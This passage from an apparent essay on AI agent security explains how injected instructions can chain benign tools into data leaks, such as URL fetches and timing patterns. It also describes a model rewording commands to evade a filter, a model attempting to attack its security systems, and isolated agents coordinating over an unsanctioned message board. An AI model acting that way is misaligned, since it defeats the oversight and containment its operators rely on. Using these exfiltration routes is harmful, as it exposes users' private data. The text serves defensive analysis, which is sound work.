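The library Shacham analyzed contained thousands of usable code fragments, while an agent may have only five tools. Five tools form 20 ordered pairs and 60 ordered triples of different tools, few enough for a developer to examine each one. But a single tool call can send an email or delete a folder, whereas a code fragment may only change a register, so an attacker may need just two or three calls. A short tool list therefore makes review much easier without making a harmful combination correspondingly unlikely.

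The parts are also less predictable than code. A processor always follows the addresses on the stack, but a model may ignore an injected instruction or make a mistake halfway through. In the census of MCP tools, most attempts to run a complete chain failed. This unreliability hinders attackers, but it also means a developer learns little from one test in which the agent behaved well.

Defenders have an advantage with AI agents that they lacked against return-oriented programming. A processor runs each fragment directly, but a model's request passes through ordinary software before it takes effect. Zhang and colleagues call this software the natural place to enforce rules. Von Hippel and Miyazono point out that tool calls are formal enough for software to check. A rule could forbid the database tool from deleting data or limit the weather tool to 100 queries per second. If such rules are too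 hard to enforce, they suggest connecting the tool to a temporary copy of the database, so that no sequence of calls to that tool could delete the original.

The software can still miss what happens inside a script the agent starts. Shah and Kathrotia tried a filter that searched commands for suspicious patterns. In one group of 30 attacks, 17 worked without the filter and 19 worked with it. The difference is too small to show that the filter made matters worse. The filter clearly did not help, though, because the model rewrote the refused commands in a form the filter did not recognise.

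Shah and Kathrotia's full defence, CompGuard, gives each tool its permissions only while that tool runs. The operating system's kernel enforces these permissions, so the agent can't get around them by rewording a command. They report that CompGuard blocked every attack that reached a forbidden operation, and that the agent still completed 98 of 100 ordinary tasks. Two attacks left partial traces before CompGuard stopped them, one of which sent 18 bytes to a test server on the same computer.

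Attackers also have less opportunity to practise. Sean Heelan, an independent security researcher, explains in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) that someone who attacks a program can work on a private copy, fail many times and use only the version that works. Inside a live network, an intruder's first wrong action can alert the owner and end the attempt. Injecting text into somebody else's agent is closer to attacking a live network, and the attacker may not know which tools or files the agent has, although anyone can install a public MCP server and practise on it.

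### A calendar reader joined to a message sender

More basically, an agent acts through a series of tool calls, and each call can change the world only in ways its tool allows. Any combination of tools is therefore limited to effects that the tools and the systems they touch can produce. But what a tool allows includes everything it could do with any input and in any state, which may be far more than its developer had in mind.

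Consider an agent with one tool that reads the user's calendar and another that sends messages. The reader changes nothing. The sender, used alone, can send only what the model already knows. Together, the tools can tell a burglar when the user will be away. This doesn't violate the limit, because the sender could always have sent that sentence if someone had supplied the dates. What the pair can disclose depends on what the sender accepts:

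| What the sender allows | What the pair can disclose |
|---|---|
| Any text to any address | Every calendar entry, to anyone |
| Any text to the user's assistant | Every calendar entry, to the assistant |
| Only "I'm running late", to the assistant | Whatever the assistant can infer from whether and when the message arrives |

Even a tool that sends only a fixed message can leak information through its timing. If the agent can choose each hour for eight hours whether to send the message, it has 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. A pattern could identify one of 256 facts, but only if the agent follows a code that the recipient knows. This is a much smaller risk than letting the agent write its own text. The developer could also keep a general sending tool and use a system such as ChainCaps to stop calendar data from reaching it.

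A tool's effects also depend on the systems behind it. If the assistant's software automatically accepts any meeting proposed in a message, a tool that sends free-text messages can also change the assistant's calendar. CERT.at recommends permissions detailed enough to separate such effects. In its example, a model is allowed to propose a calendar entry based on an email but not to delete appointments.

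### Two tools that only read

An agent with two reading tools can still leak private data if one tool opens the user's files and the other fetches web pages. To fetch a page, the second tool sends the page's address to a server, and an address can contain extra text. If the agent copies a line from a private file into the address, whoever runs the server receives that line. The tool can therefore send text to anyone who has a website, even though its description may mention only reading. Restricting it to a fixed set of complete addresses would prevent the agent from adding the line, although the choice of page would still reveal a little.

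If both tools read only local data, one from the user's calendar and the other from a folder of notes, no call sends anything outside the computer. The agent can still combine the two sources and tell the user something that neither states. This is convenient for a user who may read both sources, but it gives them no new authority. If a shared agent can read more than its user can, its reply may disclose data that the user couldn't read directly, as TrendAI's passport agent did.

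The agent's reply can also leak private data if the program displaying it automatically loads pictures from addresses in the text, because the agent could put the data in a picture's address. If the program displays only plain text, and the user is allowed to read both sources, the two tools are almost as easy to review as the four calls in seccomp's strict mode. Reading a note cannot change which files the calendar tool can open. Similarly, in the array version of Dullien's password store, changing a stored value could not change where the program looked.

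A malicious note could still lead the agent to give a false answer, and the user might act on it with authority that the agent never had. Restricting the agent's tools cannot prevent this, so even a pair of read-only local tools is harmless only if someone checks the important answers.

### Models that build exploit chains

Shacham chose his fragments by hand, and for years attacks on software were limited because few people had such skills. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) notes that turning a fault into a working attack has remained difficult for human experts despite decades of research, and it measures how well AI agents do it. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a real fault and, in most cases, two hours to turn it into an attack that runs code without permission.

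The researchers first switched off the standard defences, such as randomised addresses. They then repeated the successful tasks with those defences on:

| Model | Working attacks, defences off | Successful again, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Four other models combined | 38 | 0 |

The defences stopped most of the attacks, but the two strongest models still succeeded dozens of times between them. Both ran under special access without the usual safety filters. OpenAI's filters, once restored for GPT-5.5, blocked 88.2 percent of attempts before the agent called any tool, and the remaining attempts made no progress towards an attack.

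Heelan's own experiment included a shadow stack, which those defences lacked. He asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to exploit a previously unknown fault in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. The hardest of his six tasks also included control-flow integrity and a seccomp restriction. GPT-5.2 solved it by chaining seven function calls, which took just over three hours and cost about $50. Heelan cautions that QuickJS is far simpler than the equivalent software in a major browser, and that the agents used known gaps in the defences instead of finding new ones.

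Anthropic's report *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that the model built a chain like Shacham's without human help, a 20-gadget return-oriented program that gave a person with no account full control of a FreeBSD file server. In a test on faults in Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes later Anthropic research in which the model turned newly disclosed faults into attacks in hours instead of weeks.

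OpenAI makes similar claims about a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which it says found unknown faults in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and joined them into working chains (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In an outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27 to 59 percent. On real software and hardware, however, Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the most difficult category.

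These tests concern software faults, not sets of tools that work correctly, and an agent developing an attack can often check automatically whether the attack worked. The tests still undermine the hope that nobody will bother to find an obscure combination. The combinations that steal data from agents are often simple enough to need no special skill. Better models therefore matter most when the chain is long or a filter has blocked the obvious route.

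Skill does not give a model authority, though. OpenAI says Astra can find and exploit unknown faults in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". With only the two local readers, Astra could devise a better plan than an older model could, but it could not use those readers to send a message.

A model that can work around a restriction may not do so. OpenAI built tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of completing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran the tests itself, with its cyber safeguards off. The tests measured how the models behaved in one kind of situation, not what their tools would have allowed.

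Agents can also combine their work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents shared an unsanctioned message board and together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. However, these agents could run commands and install packages, so the incident does not show what agents with a few narrow tools could do.
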